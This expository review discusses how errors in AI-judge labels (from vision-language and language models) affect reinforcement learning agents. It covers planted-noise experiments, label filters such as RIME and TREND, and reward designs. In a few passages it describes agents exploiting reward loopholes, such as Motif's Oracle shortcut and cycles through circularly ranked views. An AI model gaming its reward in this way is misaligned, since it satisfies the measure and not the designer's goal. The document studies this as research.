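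An audit can also miss the rare observations that the judge scores too highly and that training pushes an agent towards. Suppose one observation in a thousand shows the closed drawer from a view that the judge always mistakes for an open one. An audit of 100 random observations has a 90% chance of containing no such view, and if it contains one, the measured error rate rises by only about one percentage point. Auditing the judge again on the trained agent's own observations would expose the problem, but only for the behaviour the agent has learned so far.

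## Experiments with errors planted at a known rate

To find out how a judge's errors affect an agent, researchers build a simulated judge from the true reward, make it err at a rate they choose, and train agents on its labels. If only the error rate changes between runs, they can attribute differences in learning to the errors. An audit counts a judge's errors but doesn't show their effect on an agent.

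### Labels of set accuracy

Müller and Kudenko planted labelling errors for the door-opening task in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. Their simulated judge applies the same rule as the reference labels in their audit, comparing the door's position first and the gripper's distance from the handle second. It then flips each verdict with probability $1-a$, where $a$ is the chosen accuracy. The signal factor is $J = 2a-1$, which is 1 for perfect labels, 0.2 at 60% accuracy and −1 when every label is wrong.

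The agent's true reward is 1 for each step at which the door is open. The reward model trained on the labels enters only as a potential,

$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r(s))$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. The labels can therefore affect how fast the agent learns but not which policies are best.

Over 20 runs at each setting, agents generally learned faster with more accurate labels, and labels helped at 60% accuracy and above, even though the signal at 60% is weak. If the reward model averages out the flipped labels and its scores centre on zero, the potentials of the best and worst states differ by only roughly 0.18 at 60% accuracy, whereas perfect labels could bring the difference close to 0.9.

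When fewer than half the labels were right, the agents tended to start more slowly than sparse-reward agents without shaping, but later overtook them, even when every label was wrong. The shaping theorem explains why wrong labels didn't prevent the agents from eventually succeeding, but not why those labels helped.

Müller and Kudenko suggest that shaping made exploration more efficient even when it pointed away from the goal. The shaping formula offers one possible explanation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that stays in a state with potential $\Phi$ loses $0.01\Phi$ per step, or about $\Phi$ in the long run. The agent's estimates of future reward usually start near zero and fall towards $-\Phi$ for familiar states that never lead to success, while rarely tried actions may still have estimates near zero. This favours trying those actions, whether or not the labels are right. Reversed labels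 could strengthen the effect at the start, because they give the highest potential to a closed door and a distant gripper.

The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the shaped agents also had a smaller memory. They learned from their last 200,000 steps, while the baseline agents learned from up to a million. If an agent first opens the door after 800,000 steps, that success makes up four times as large a share of the smaller memory, so the agent trains on it four times as often. This could speed up learning even if the potential had no effect.

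Luck is a third possibility. Müller and Kudenko observe that baseline runs either find the goal by chance and then learn quickly, or never find it. If 30% of runs find it, the standard error of that rate over 20 runs is about 10 percentage points. They compare every accuracy level with the same baseline, so an unlucky baseline would make all of them look good by comparison.

Two further sets of runs would help to separate these explanations. One would use a constant potential, which keeps the penalty for staying put but removes the labels. The other would give the baseline the smaller memory, to show how much the memory matters. Without these runs, the result isn't evidence that wrong labels contain useful guidance. The result also casts doubt on small gains with real judges. Ovis2's labels for the same task were no better than chance, yet agents shaped by them did slightly better than the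 sparse-reward baseline, and might have done so without a judge.

### Rewards withheld and rewards added

Huang and colleagues planted false positives and false negatives separately to test their claim that false positives do more harm. They simulated two judges, both given the states that fulfil the written instructions. One rewards the agent for reaching these subgoals, but with a share $x$ of the rewarding states removed, which creates false negatives. The other rewards every subgoal and also gives a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering a share $x$ of the map, which creates false positives. The false positives lowered the agents' final scores more than the false negatives did.

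The two judges make very different amounts of error, though. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and five subgoals worth 1 each, and $x$ is 20%. The first judge withholds one reward of 1. The second adds 200 false rewards of 0.1 each, which total 20, or four times the total of the genuine rewards. Ten false rewards, covering 1% of the map, would be enough to match the reward the first judge withholds. The experiment therefore can't show that a false reward does more harm than a missing reward of the same size.

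The result is more informative about error rates. Each judge errs in a share $x$ of the places where it could make its kind of error. Few locations are subgoals, so there are far more places for false positives than for false negatives. Real judges face the same imbalance when success is rare, so the result agrees with the earlier calculation for such tasks.

An agent could collect the reward from each false positive only once, so it couldn't keep collecting reward by standing still. The false positives worked like an exploration bonus for an arbitrary part of the map. Even so, they did harm. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the damage, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help exploration.

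### Filtering out wrong labels

A designer can try to remove wrong labels before the reward model learns from them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) filters comparison labels on the assumption that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. If so, a wrong label should conflict with the reward model's prediction and have a large loss.

They work out how large. Suppose the loss on the correct label for a pair is at most $\rho$. The reward model then gives the right verdict a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so the loss on the wrong label is at least

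$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

for small $\rho$. If $\rho$ is 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and wrong ones have losses of at least 2.35, so a threshold separates them easily. However, if the reward model gives the right verdict a probability of only 55%, the losses are 0.60 for a correct label and 0.80 for a wrong one. The filter therefore works best on pairs that the reward model can already tell apart.

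RIME sets its threshold with this formula and adds a margin that shrinks during training. It needs the margin because the agent keeps reaching unfamiliar states, where even correct labels can have large losses. RIME trains on labels whose loss is below the threshold. If a label's loss exceeds 6.9, which means the reward model gives that label a probability of less than one in a thousand, RIME reverses the label and trains on it too. It leaves out the labels in between.

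An untrained reward model can't separate good labels from bad ones, so RIME first trains it to predict an exploration bonus. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues report that RIME outperformed earlier methods, including PEBBLE, on robot tasks with randomly flipped labels. PEBBLE, a widely used method from 2021, doesn't filter labels.

A reward model that selects its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, therefore trained three reward models in a ring. Each model selects the 60% of labels in a batch with the smallest losses and passes them to the next. The method still assumes that labels with small losses are correct, and it relies on the three models making different mistakes. To encourage different mistakes, the researchers start the models from different random weights and train them on the data in different orders. They also give the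 agent one to three expert demonstrations to imitate.

PEBBLE failed completely on Meta-World's button-pressing task when 40% of labels were flipped. The three-model filter raised the success rate to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. A demonstration without the filter helped much less.

In the hammering task, also with 40% of labels flipped, the filter raised the share of correct labels from 60% to about 80%. In a batch of 100 labels, it kept 48 correct and 12 wrong, and discarded 12 correct and 28 wrong. $J$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6. But the remaining errors are no longer random, because they are the wrong labels to which a reward model gave a high probability.

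### Errors tied to what the robot does

RIME and TREND both use random flips for their tests with planted errors. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, made the errors depend on what the robot does. Their simulated judge compares two short segments of behaviour, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$, by their true returns and flips the verdict with probability $N(\tau_1,\tau_2)$. For uniform errors, $N$ is constant. For what they call feature-dependent noise, it varies with the segments:

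| Type of error | Comparisons the judge tends to get wrong |
|---|---|
| Similarity | The segments are close together, measured on the raw states and actions or on a compressed encoding of them |
| Magnitude | The segments differ in the average size of a chosen feature, such as the torque at the robot's joints |
| Margin | The current reward model gives the segments nearly equal scores |
| Hybrid | The pair ranks high on a weighted mix of margin and either similarity or magnitude |
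| Adversarial | The current reward model finds the wrong verdict plausible |

One version of the similarity error, for example, uses

$$N(\tau_1,\tau_2) = \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{1}{\|\tau_1-\tau_2\|^2}\right)$$

so the judge always errs on very close pairs and rarely on distant ones. For margin errors, the judge flips a fixed fraction of the pairs, starting with those the reward model scores most nearly alike. These errors move as the reward model learns.

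The magnitude error is defined less satisfactorily. Swapping the two segments changes its flip probability from $N$ to $1-N$, so the average over both orders is one half. Li and colleagues report error rates of 10% to 40%, which must depend on some further step.

They tested six tasks: three with simulated bodies that walk or run, and three from Meta-World. The clearest reversal came in the hammering task. These are average returns over five runs:

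| Type of error | RIME, 20% wrong | PEBBLE, 20% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong | PEBBLE, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2,616 | 1,608 | 2,391 | 437 |
| Similarity (raw distance) | 1,066 | 2,023 | 851 | 599 |
| Hybrid of similarity and margin | 954 | 2,129 | 821 | 1,584 |
| Margin | 1,212 | 1,811 | 860 | 878 |
| Magnitude | 2,798 | 1,610 | 1,477 | 646 |

RIME beats PEBBLE, which has no filter, when the errors are uniform. With 20% similarity errors, RIME's return is only about half of PEBBLE's. Returns varied widely between runs, so this gap is only about twice its standard error.

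The loss calculation explains why RIME's filter has trouble with margin errors, which fall on pairs for which right and wrong labels have nearly the same loss. Similar segments often have similar scores, so the same applies to many similarity errors. This doesn't explain why filtering would be worse than doing nothing. The reason may be that the reward model learns a consistent pattern from a judge that gets nearly all close pairs wrong, and the filter then discards the correct labels that contradict that pattern. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

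Errors tied to a feature can be easier to handle than uniform errors. In the hammering task, RIME scored 2,755 with 40% magnitude errors, compared with 972 for uniform errors. Li and colleagues suggest that the filter can learn to recognise the affected pairs. They also note that mistakes about similar segments often do little damage, since such segments tend to have similar true rewards.

RIME failed to come first among four methods in 94% of conditions in a running task, 63% in a walking task and 56% in a task with a four-legged robot. These counts are meant to show that the problem is general, but four equally good methods would each miss first place 75% of the time, so RIME did better than chance in the last two tasks.

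In the published results, PEBBLE had a higher average return than RIME in 39 of the 132 combinations of task, error type and error rate that did not involve adversarial errors. With uniform errors, it did so in 4 of 24. Of those 39, 18 were on the running task and 7 on the hammering task. RIME's filter therefore usually still helped, but it was less dependable against errors it wasn't designed for.

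In the walking task, Li and colleagues also tried leaving out the pairs most likely to have similarity errors. When they knew the error rate, this consistently improved on RIME alone. To use this method, a designer would first have to audit the judge to find out which kinds of pair it gets wrong.

### Do language models err in the same way?

Li and colleagues compared these planted errors with those of a real judge. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL label image pairs in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in a Meta-World task where a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. They then trained other agents on labels with the same share of uniform errors. Higher returns are better in both tasks:

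| Task | Judge's size (parameters) | Wrong labels | Return with the judge's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

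The smallest judge got nearly half its CartPole labels wrong, yet its agent learned to balance the pole fairly well. When the same share of errors was spread uniformly across all pairs, the agent failed completely. Li and colleagues explain that most of the judge's mistakes involved similar images. If a judge guesses on close pairs and is always right on the others, an error rate of 45.8% means it guesses on about 92% of pairs. The reward model could still learn from the other 8% that an upright pole is better than a falling one, whereas uniform errors corrupt those clear cases too.

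They conclude that errors by vision-language models resemble similarity errors, but the evidence is weak. With the two larger judges in CartPole, uniform errors led to better returns than the judges' own errors, and the soccer results were mixed. They ran each of the larger judges only once. They support their conclusion with examples of misjudged images but don't report how the error rate changes with similarity. In one example, the judge failed to notice that the ball was already in the goal, which doesn't fit their explanation.

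Even so, filters designed for random errors can work on real ones. In the TREND experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled pairs in a drawer-opening task, and 36.4% of its labels were wrong. An agent trained on the unfiltered labels succeeded about 20% of the time, or about 40% with a demonstration. With TREND, which combines the filter with demonstrations, it succeeded about 90% of the time. In the hammering and button-pressing tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly. If half the labels are wrong at random, $J$ is zero and no filter can identify the correct ones from the labels alone.

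Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, use RIME's thresholds to decide when to seek a more reliable label. Their system, ROVED, labels pairs of segments with a fast similarity model. It keeps the labels with small losses, reverses those with very large ones, and sends some of the uncertain pairs in between to a person or a large vision-language model. It also uses the reliable labels to fine-tune the similarity model.

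Ghosh and colleagues report that ROVED matched PEBBLE's performance on robot-arm tasks with 50% to 80% fewer reliable labels. Randomly choosing which pairs to send for reliable labels worked less well, but sometimes still outperformed PEBBLE with the same number of reliable labels.

ROVED sends pairs to the reliable judge when the reward model is uncertain, so it won't catch mistakes that the reward model has already learned. Suppose the similarity model consistently overrates views in which the arm hides the drawer handle. The reward model learns largely from the similarity model's labels, so it may learn the same error. If it does, its loss on these pairs is small, and ROVED never sends them to the judge. Sending a few random pairs as well would give the judge a chance to find such errors.

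### From planted errors to real judges

The CartPole results show why a designer can't predict a real judge's effect from its accuracy alone. Müller and Kudenko's experiment measures the effect of random flips at 60% accuracy, but a real judge with the same accuracy may make its errors in very different places.

Random flips model some real errors fairly well, such as Ovis2's bias towards the second image once the designer has shuffled each pair, but they are a poor model of its mistakes on the drawer task, which shuffling doesn't fix. Li and colleagues' errors are closer to those mistakes, but they depend on states and actions recorded by the simulator, not directly on the shadows, camera angles or hidden objects that can mislead a judge working from images.

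Flipped labels also leave out an important kind of bias. Li and colleagues' magnitude errors depend on how much torque the robot uses, but a flip reverses whichever verdict was right, so the reward model needn't learn that high torque is good. Llama 2's preference for long messages in NetHack was different, because it always raised the score of the longer message. An experimenter could plant a bias like this by making the simulated judge prefer $\tau_1$ whenever

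$$G(\tau_1) + b\,f(\tau_1) > G(\tau_2) + b\,f(\tau_2)$$

where $G$ is the true return, $f$ measures the favoured feature and $b$ sets the strength of the bias.

None of these experiments planted a bias of this form. Huang and colleagues' added rewards come closest, since they favour particular places, but the agent could collect each one only once. With a small $b$, the judge would get only close comparisons wrong and could do well in an audit of ordinary behaviour, but an agent that could keep increasing $f$ could still exploit the error.

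## Experiments that swap the judge or the reward model

Planted errors are easy to control, but they may not resemble a real judge's mistakes. Researchers can also train the same kind of agent with different judges, or keep the judge and change how they convert its labels into a reward. The agent then trains on real errors, although the researchers rarely know how many there are or where they occur.

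### GPT-4 and a hand-written judge

Sancaktar and colleagues ran the closest test of whether a judge's noise hinders an exploring agent. They trained four versions of SENSEI in Robodesk, distilling each judge's verdicts and letting each agent explore for a million steps without a task.

| Judge | Agent that collected the images | Quantile for the switch | Weight on interest above the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
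| GPT-4, right camera only | Plan2Explore | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4, two cameras that agree | Plan2Explore | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Hand-written | Plan2Explore | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Hand-written | CEE-US | 0.80 | 0.01 |

CEE-US is an exploring agent that receives the objects' positions instead of camera images, so it handles objects in more complex ways than Plan2Explore does.

On average, all four versions interacted with objects more than Plan2Explore did, and the two with the hand-written judge had the most interactions. On the Plan2Explore images, GPT-4's agents behaved similarly to the hand-written judge's agent, but they had fewer interactions overall and neither fully matched it. Sancaktar and colleagues believe they fell short because GPT-4 provides "a much noisier signal of interestingness", which is harder to optimise.

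SENSEI didn't measure the noise in GPT-4's judgements. Distillation rules out scatter, so GPT-4's mistakes could only squeeze the scores together or put some in the wrong order. Squeezing them evenly should do little harm, because it doesn't change which states lie above a quantile and the learner normalises the scale of its rewards. If noise is the cause at all, wrong rankings and uneven squeezing are more likely explanations. GPT-4's judgements may also have followed a consistent but different standard of what is interesting.

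One test would be to flip the hand-written judge's verdicts at random until they disagreed with the originals as often as GPT-4's do. If an agent trained on the flipped verdicts did as badly as the one trained on GPT-4's verdicts, random errors would be enough to explain the gap.

The researchers' definition of an interaction also favours the hand-written judge. They counted one whenever a button, the drawer or the cabinet moved by more than a set amount, or another object moved faster than a set speed. The hand-written judge labels a state interesting if almost any object is moving, so its agent trained on something close to the outcome measure. GPT-4 judged still images, which don't show speed.

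The reward model also scores each image on its own. If a block is sliding in one image and resting at the same spot in another, the hand-written judge labels the two differently, but the reward model has to give them nearly the same score. The agent's reward is therefore noisy even when the labels come from the hand-written judge.

Sancaktar and colleagues used the hand-written judge to choose the Plan2Explore pairs. This probably excluded many close calls for GPT-4, which would have narrowed the gap. But it also favoured pairs on which the hand-written judge gave a clear verdict, which could have widened the gap.

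The different settings in the table are another possible cause. When the researchers replaced the switch with fixed weights, the agent's behaviour depended heavily on which weights they chose, much more than it did with the switch. They also tried the settings from all four rows on the two-camera version and kept the best, so giving GPT-4's agent the hand-written judge's settings wouldn't have let it catch up. However, the reward models' own training settings also differed.

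Each version had only three runs. If two versions have the same standard deviation between runs, their averages must differ by about 1.6 times that amount for the difference to be twice its standard error. The ordering of the versions is therefore more reliable than the size of any gap, and differences for single objects are even weaker evidence.

### Camera views and starting data

Cleaner labels didn't help with every object in the comparison between one camera and two. The two-camera agent interacted more with the drawer, which the left camera shows more clearly. The agent trained with only the right camera's labels interacted more with the ball and blocks, which usually start on the right side of the table. Its labels also covered all 200,000 pairs, whereas the two-camera agent's agreement check discarded about 30%. That check may have removed correct labels for events that only one camera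 showed well.

The two versions with the hand-written judge use the same judge but different images. With Plan2Explore's images, the agent concentrated on the sliding cabinet and the upright block. Plan2Explore's arm stretches often push these objects, so the new agent reinforced a behaviour already present in the data. With CEE-US's images, the agent interacted more overall, especially with the ball, the flat block and the drawer.

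So even with a judge that reads the simulator directly, the agent gets a narrow reward if the labelled images show a narrow range of behaviour. GPT-4 was not run on the CEE-US images, so it is unclear whether better coverage would close or widen the gap between the judges.

### Larger judges and reworded prompts

Klissarov and colleagues varied only the size of the judge in Motif, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters to label messages for an agent that had to reach the third level of the dungeon. Larger judges led to higher success rates.

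The agent trained with the largest judge, the 70-billion-parameter version, also did best at finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. But success rate on this task is a poor measure of label quality, because that agent mostly succeeded through a loophole and hardly ever went below the first level.

A reworded prompt with almost the same meaning led the agent to learn to go down the dungeon and find the real Oracle instead. The two prompts gave similar results on the game score, which an agent can raise in many ways. Leaving out the hints about good play lowered the score, although the agent still did well.

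Changing what the prompt asked for also had clear effects. An agent trained on a preference for gold collected 106% more gold than an agent whose prompt contained no hints, and one trained on a preference for combat killed 150% more monsters than the same baseline. A preference for descending increased descents by only 17%. The labels evidently influence behaviour, but the effect of a small change in wording may range from minor to decisive, depending on the task.

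In Robodesk, Sancaktar and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the scene and suggest interesting behaviour, then used its answer in place of their own definition of interesting behaviour. The resulting agent interacted with objects about as often as the original agent.

Model size mattered less with a newer generation of models. When Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions on the game score or the Oracle task. They conclude that the smaller model is good enough at judging messages for these tasks. With five runs per model, they could have missed a moderate difference, and they didn't compare the two models' error rates.

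*VLM-AR3L* compares agents trained with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash and two small open models, Phi-3.5 and MiniCPM-o 2.6, and reports how accurate each model's labels were. Agent performance broadly followed label accuracy. With the prompts used for training, average accuracy over the ten tasks was 79% for Gemini, 64% for Phi-3.5 and 57% for MiniCPM.

One result doesn't fit a simple link between label accuracy and the agent's success. In a task where the agent slides a glass of water to a target without spilling it, Gemini's 70% accuracy came from a longer prompt than the one used in training. With the training prompt, it labelled only 58 of 100 pairs correctly, which is hard to distinguish from guessing and gives a signal factor $J$ of 0.16. Yet the agent trained on Gemini's labels succeeded in every evaluation. The glass moves along a single line, so a reward model with only a weak tendency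 in the right direction may have been enough. The test pairs may also have been harder to label than the ones the agent produced.

### How much the judge contributes

A reward built from a judge's labels usually has other components, and these can account for much of the agent's performance. Motif, for example, divides its reward by message counts raised to an exponent $\beta$. Klissarov and colleagues found that the game score was stable across a wide range of $\beta$, but that the method failed when $\beta$ was 0, which removes the count.

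The failure arose because Llama 2 favoured messages about weapons and armour, but the agent had no actions for using those items in this task. Without the count, the agent kept pursuing them anyway. A good human player would also favour these messages, so the judge's choices wouldn't have been classed as errors in an audit against human preferences.

The threshold meant to screen out noisy low scores mattered less, and results were similar across a wide range of settings. This suggests either that noise among low scores did little harm or that the count already limited the harm.

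Motif tested whether dividing by the message count was enough to explain its results. It gave every message a reward of 1 before the division, as if the judge rated all messages equally. The resulting agent performed much worse than Motif's, so Llama 2's labels did contribute to the results.

Zheng and colleagues tested an intermediate judge, which adds up standard vectors for the words in a message and rewards the message according to how closely the total matches a sentence about killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. This crude judge came close to Motif on several tasks when used with the count, but without the count the agent never succeeded in any of the three tasks they tried.

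One reward signal barely distinguished two opposite goals: collect gold but avoid combat, and fight monsters but leave the gold. Both sentences mention gold and fighting, and the two agents trained on this signal behaved almost identically. When agents were trained on a language model's labels for the same goals, one concentrated on gold and the other on combat.

The crude judge's good results suggest that matching words is nearly enough for the standard NetHack tasks. If so, comparing the two sizes of Llama 3.1 on those tasks can't show much about how they differ, since both are competent language models.

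### The same labels in a different reward

*VLM-AR3L* keeps the judge's labels and adds a second way of turning them into a reward. Besides the usual reward model, which scores single images, the researchers train a network to compare two images. During training it compares the agent's current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. Let $p^+$ be the probability it gives to the current image being better, and $p^-$ the probability it gives to the earlier image being better when the two swap places. The relative reward is

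$$r^{\text{rel}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > \tau \text{ and } p^- < 1-\tau \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > \tau \text{ and } p^+ < 1-\tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives the average of this and the ordinary score. A network that favoured whichever image came first would make both $p^+$ and $p^-$ high, so it would give no reward. Removing this check lowered performance noticeably.

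The threshold $\tau$ is only 0.52, which corresponds to a gap of 0.08 between two Bradley–Terry scores. Random label errors pull the network's predictions toward 50%, and the low threshold largely offsets this. Suppose 40% of labels are wrong at random and two images have a true score gap of 1. A network that fits the labels perfectly would still assign a probability of 54.6% to the better image being preferred, so the agent would get the full reward of 1. However, a small error in the network's prediction can also give the agent the full reward.

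The researchers compared this design with RL-VLM-F, which uses only scores for single images. Both used Gemini's labels. All agents succeeded on the six simpler tasks, but results differed in Minecraft:

| Task | Gemini's accuracy | Scores only | Scores and comparisons | Hand-written dense reward | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 82% | 53% | 85% | 99% | 84% |
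| Milk a cow | 78% | 50% | 95% | 38% | 37% |
| Shear a sheep | 80% | 47% | 70% | 67% | 47% |
| Hunt a cow | 76% | 29% | 52% | 58% | 15% |

The last four columns show success rates from the best point in training, averaged over three runs. Adding comparisons raised success by an average of 31 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17 points. The evidence for the second reward is therefore suggestive, and the result on any single task is inconclusive.

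The result for milking a cow is much clearer. Gemini mislabels about one pair in five, yet the agent learned far better from its labels than from a reward with no labelling errors. The hand-written dense reward credits the agent for getting closer to a cow and then for collecting milk. It gives an agent already beside the cow no guidance on how to use the bucket, which Gemini's labels may have provided. In Razin and colleagues' language-model experiments, models could also learn faster from an imperfect reward than from the true one.

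Relative rewards can also describe tasks that a single score can't. In a test called RingWorld, the agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. No set of scores can make every clockwise step an improvement, because the agent eventually returns to where it started. Agents with relative rewards learned the task, while those with absolute rewards failed.

This flexibility also allows the network to make circular errors, such as ranking view B above A, C above B and A above C. An agent that cycles through the three views at the right pace then gets a reward for every comparison without making any progress. A model that gives each view one score can't produce all three rankings at once, so it can't reward such a loop.

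### Ratings and noise-tolerant losses

*ERL-VLM* (2025) asks a vision-language model for ratings instead of comparisons. The model judges one item at a time, so it can't favour the second of two images. But it has to use the rating scale consistently, which comparisons don't require.

*ERL-VLM* also trains its reward model with a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels. A standard loss of this kind is the mean absolute error, and comparison labels show how it works. Let $q$ be the probability that the reward model gives to the correct verdict. The loss is $1-q$ if the label is correct and $q$ if it is wrong. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of labels are wrong at random, the average loss is

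$$(1-\epsilon)(1-q) + \epsilon q = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)(1-q)$$

This is a constant plus $J$ times the loss with perfect labels, so the best value of $q$ is still 1 as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With the usual Bradley–Terry loss, the best value is $1-\epsilon$, which is why random errors push the scores closer together.

This tolerance has two drawbacks. When a judge prefers one image 60% of the time because the two are close, the loss still pushes $q$ towards 1, so it loses the distinction between a slight preference and a strong one. The reward model also learns slowly from labels to which it assigns a low probability. If $q$ is 0.01, a correct label changes the score gap only a hundredth as much as under the usual loss. This limits the damage from wrong labels but can also preserve the model's existing mistakes, as filtering does.

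Müller and Kudenko found no gain from a noise-tolerant loss in their own system, and the errors they found in their audit may explain why. On the drawer task, Ovis2 chose wrongly slightly more than half the time, so a loss that restores the majority verdict at full strength would teach the reward model the wrong order.

### What distillation does to noise

Distillation seems to remove some noise in *VLM-AR3L*. The paper compares a network trained on Phi-3.5's verdicts with querying Phi-3.5 directly at every step. The network consistently led to better performance and needed about one-twentieth as many queries. The paper explains that training on many verdicts produces a more stable comparison than any single verdict.

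But the two methods also give the judge different pairs of images to compare. Direct queries use images from nearby moments, which often look almost the same. The network learns from pairs drawn at random from the agent's memory, which usually differ more. Some of the improvement may therefore come from Phi-3.5 judging easier pairs and the network then applying what it learned to the harder ones.

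Subtracting one image's ordinary score from another's also worked less well than the trained comparison. This makes sense when the true difference between the images is small, because the errors in both scores don't shrink with it.

Zheng and colleagues' ONI system shows what a reward model adds when labels are missing. Its lookup table did surprisingly well with the full set of labels, probably because many useful messages recur early in NetHack. The classifier was modestly but consistently better, and the ranking model showed no significant gain over the classifier.

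The difference became much larger with only 1% of the labels, which would be about 8,000 in a typical run. The lookup table, which gives no reward for unlabelled messages, did much worse, while the classifier performed about as well as before. If the classifier has learned that killing a newt is helpful, it can reward killing a jackal without another label.

This experiment removed labels at random but didn't make the remaining ones less accurate, so it shows that distillation can make up for missing labels, but not that it can correct wrong ones. It also suggests that random errors weren't a serious problem for the classifier, since having a hundred times fewer labels to average over made little difference. Removing labels at random would leave systematic errors unchanged.

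Running the judge on four GPUs instead of one produced many more labels but didn't significantly change performance either. Klissarov and colleagues found that performance fell only slightly when they cut Motif's 500,000 pairs to around 100,000 by removing those from unusually good or bad episodes. It collapsed only when a few tens of thousands of pairs remained, although by then the data were also much less varied.

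Which observations receive labels can matter more than how many. When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicate captions before choosing pairs for the ranking model, the agent failed to learn. The blank message appears constantly during play, but after deduplication it was one of about 70,000 captions, so only around one pair in 35,000 included it.

These results suggest that the model needs reliable scores for common captions. The way ONI normalises its rewards may explain why. It subtracts the average score over the agent's experience, then rewards only messages whose normalised score is above a threshold, which was zero in these runs. If blank messages dominate that experience, their score largely determines the average. Overrating this one caption could then leave many useful messages without a reward.

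Distillation can also hide errors. In ONI, the judge labels each caption only once, so the classifier's training data contains no disagreement between independent labels that could reveal when the judge was unsure. As training progresses, the classifier's outputs move close to 0 or 1, and Zheng and colleagues found little difference between using these probabilities as rewards and rounding them. A lucky guess can therefore end up with as confident a score as a well-founded verdict.

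The ability to generalise that helped the classifier at 1% of the labels can also spread mistakes. ONI's prompt to the judge describes the message "You hear someone counting money." as extremely helpful because it suggests treasure nearby. A classifier trained on that label might also reward other messages about distant sounds, even if the judge would have labelled them unhelpful. A lookup table would confine the mistake to one message.

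## What agents do when the judge is left uncorrected

An agent trained on a judge's labels may behave strangely because the labels are wrong, because the labels are right but the reward is higher for something the designer didn't want, or because the agent never found the behaviour that earns the most reward. Better labels help only in the first case.

### Similarity rewards and a novelty bonus

Huang and colleagues trained agents on similarity scores in Montezuma's Revenge, Crafter and a Minigrid task in which the agent must touch at least three objects in a set order. The scores came from two reward models. Pixl2R compares the current frame with an instruction, and ELLM- compares the instruction with recent changes in what the agent sees. Every agent also received the environment's own sparse reward and learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For comparison, they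 trained some agents without a judge and others with DEIR, an exploration bonus for novel observations.

| Added to the environment's reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and novelty bonus | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

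The scores combine the agent's success rates $s_k$ on $N$ subtasks:

$$\text{Score} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\ln(1+s_k)\Big) - 1$$

When success rates are expressed in percent, a rise from 0% to 1% on a subtask adds about as much to the sum as a rise from 50% to 100%. This favours agents that occasionally succeed at many different subtasks, so it may overstate the benefit of the novelty bonus.

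In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did better without a judge than with either reward model. The difference was clearest in Minigrid, where adding Pixl2R to the novelty bonus cut the score from 55.5 to 17.3. Both agents had the same bonus, so a missing incentive to explore can't explain the drop. A wrong goal is also an unlikely cause, since the instructions name the objects that the task requires. The remaining explanations are the judge's errors and the way the system turns scores into rewards.

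Huang and colleagues mapped where agents received rewards during training to see the errors. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was supposed to fetch a key and leave the room, but it got rewards over large parts of the room, even for falling off cliffs. In environments without a fixed camera, the researchers counted the steps between each reward and the agent reaching the goal. They classed early rewards as false positives and late ones as false negatives. Minigrid had many late rewards, which they attribute to its abstract shapes looking nothing like the images the models were first trained on. False positives therefore don't fully explain the Minigrid result, and a reward that comes a step or two early may even help.

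The reward scheme probably made these errors more harmful. Both reward models give reward at every step up to a cap of 2 per instruction, so if walking around earns 0.2 per step, the system moves on to the next instruction after ten steps, whether or not the agent has touched the first object. The agents also used a discount factor of 0.95 in Minigrid, so a goal reward of 1 that is 45 steps away has a discounted value of only about 0.1, which small similarity rewards can easily outweigh.

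The cliff rewards are more striking but seem to have done less damage. Agents given the novelty bonus in Montezuma's Revenge scored 0.176 and 0.178 with a judge and 0.174 without one. If these scores use the same percentage scale, an agent that always completed three of the game's 97 instructions and never the others would score 0.15. None of the agents got far, so poor exploration explains most of this result.

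A reward map also doesn't show that an agent learned to fall in order to get reward, because untrained agents fall off cliffs too. Showing this would require evidence that falls became more common during training. Some indirect support comes from agents trained on a simulated judge with planted false positives, which often ended up in the same kind of dead end.

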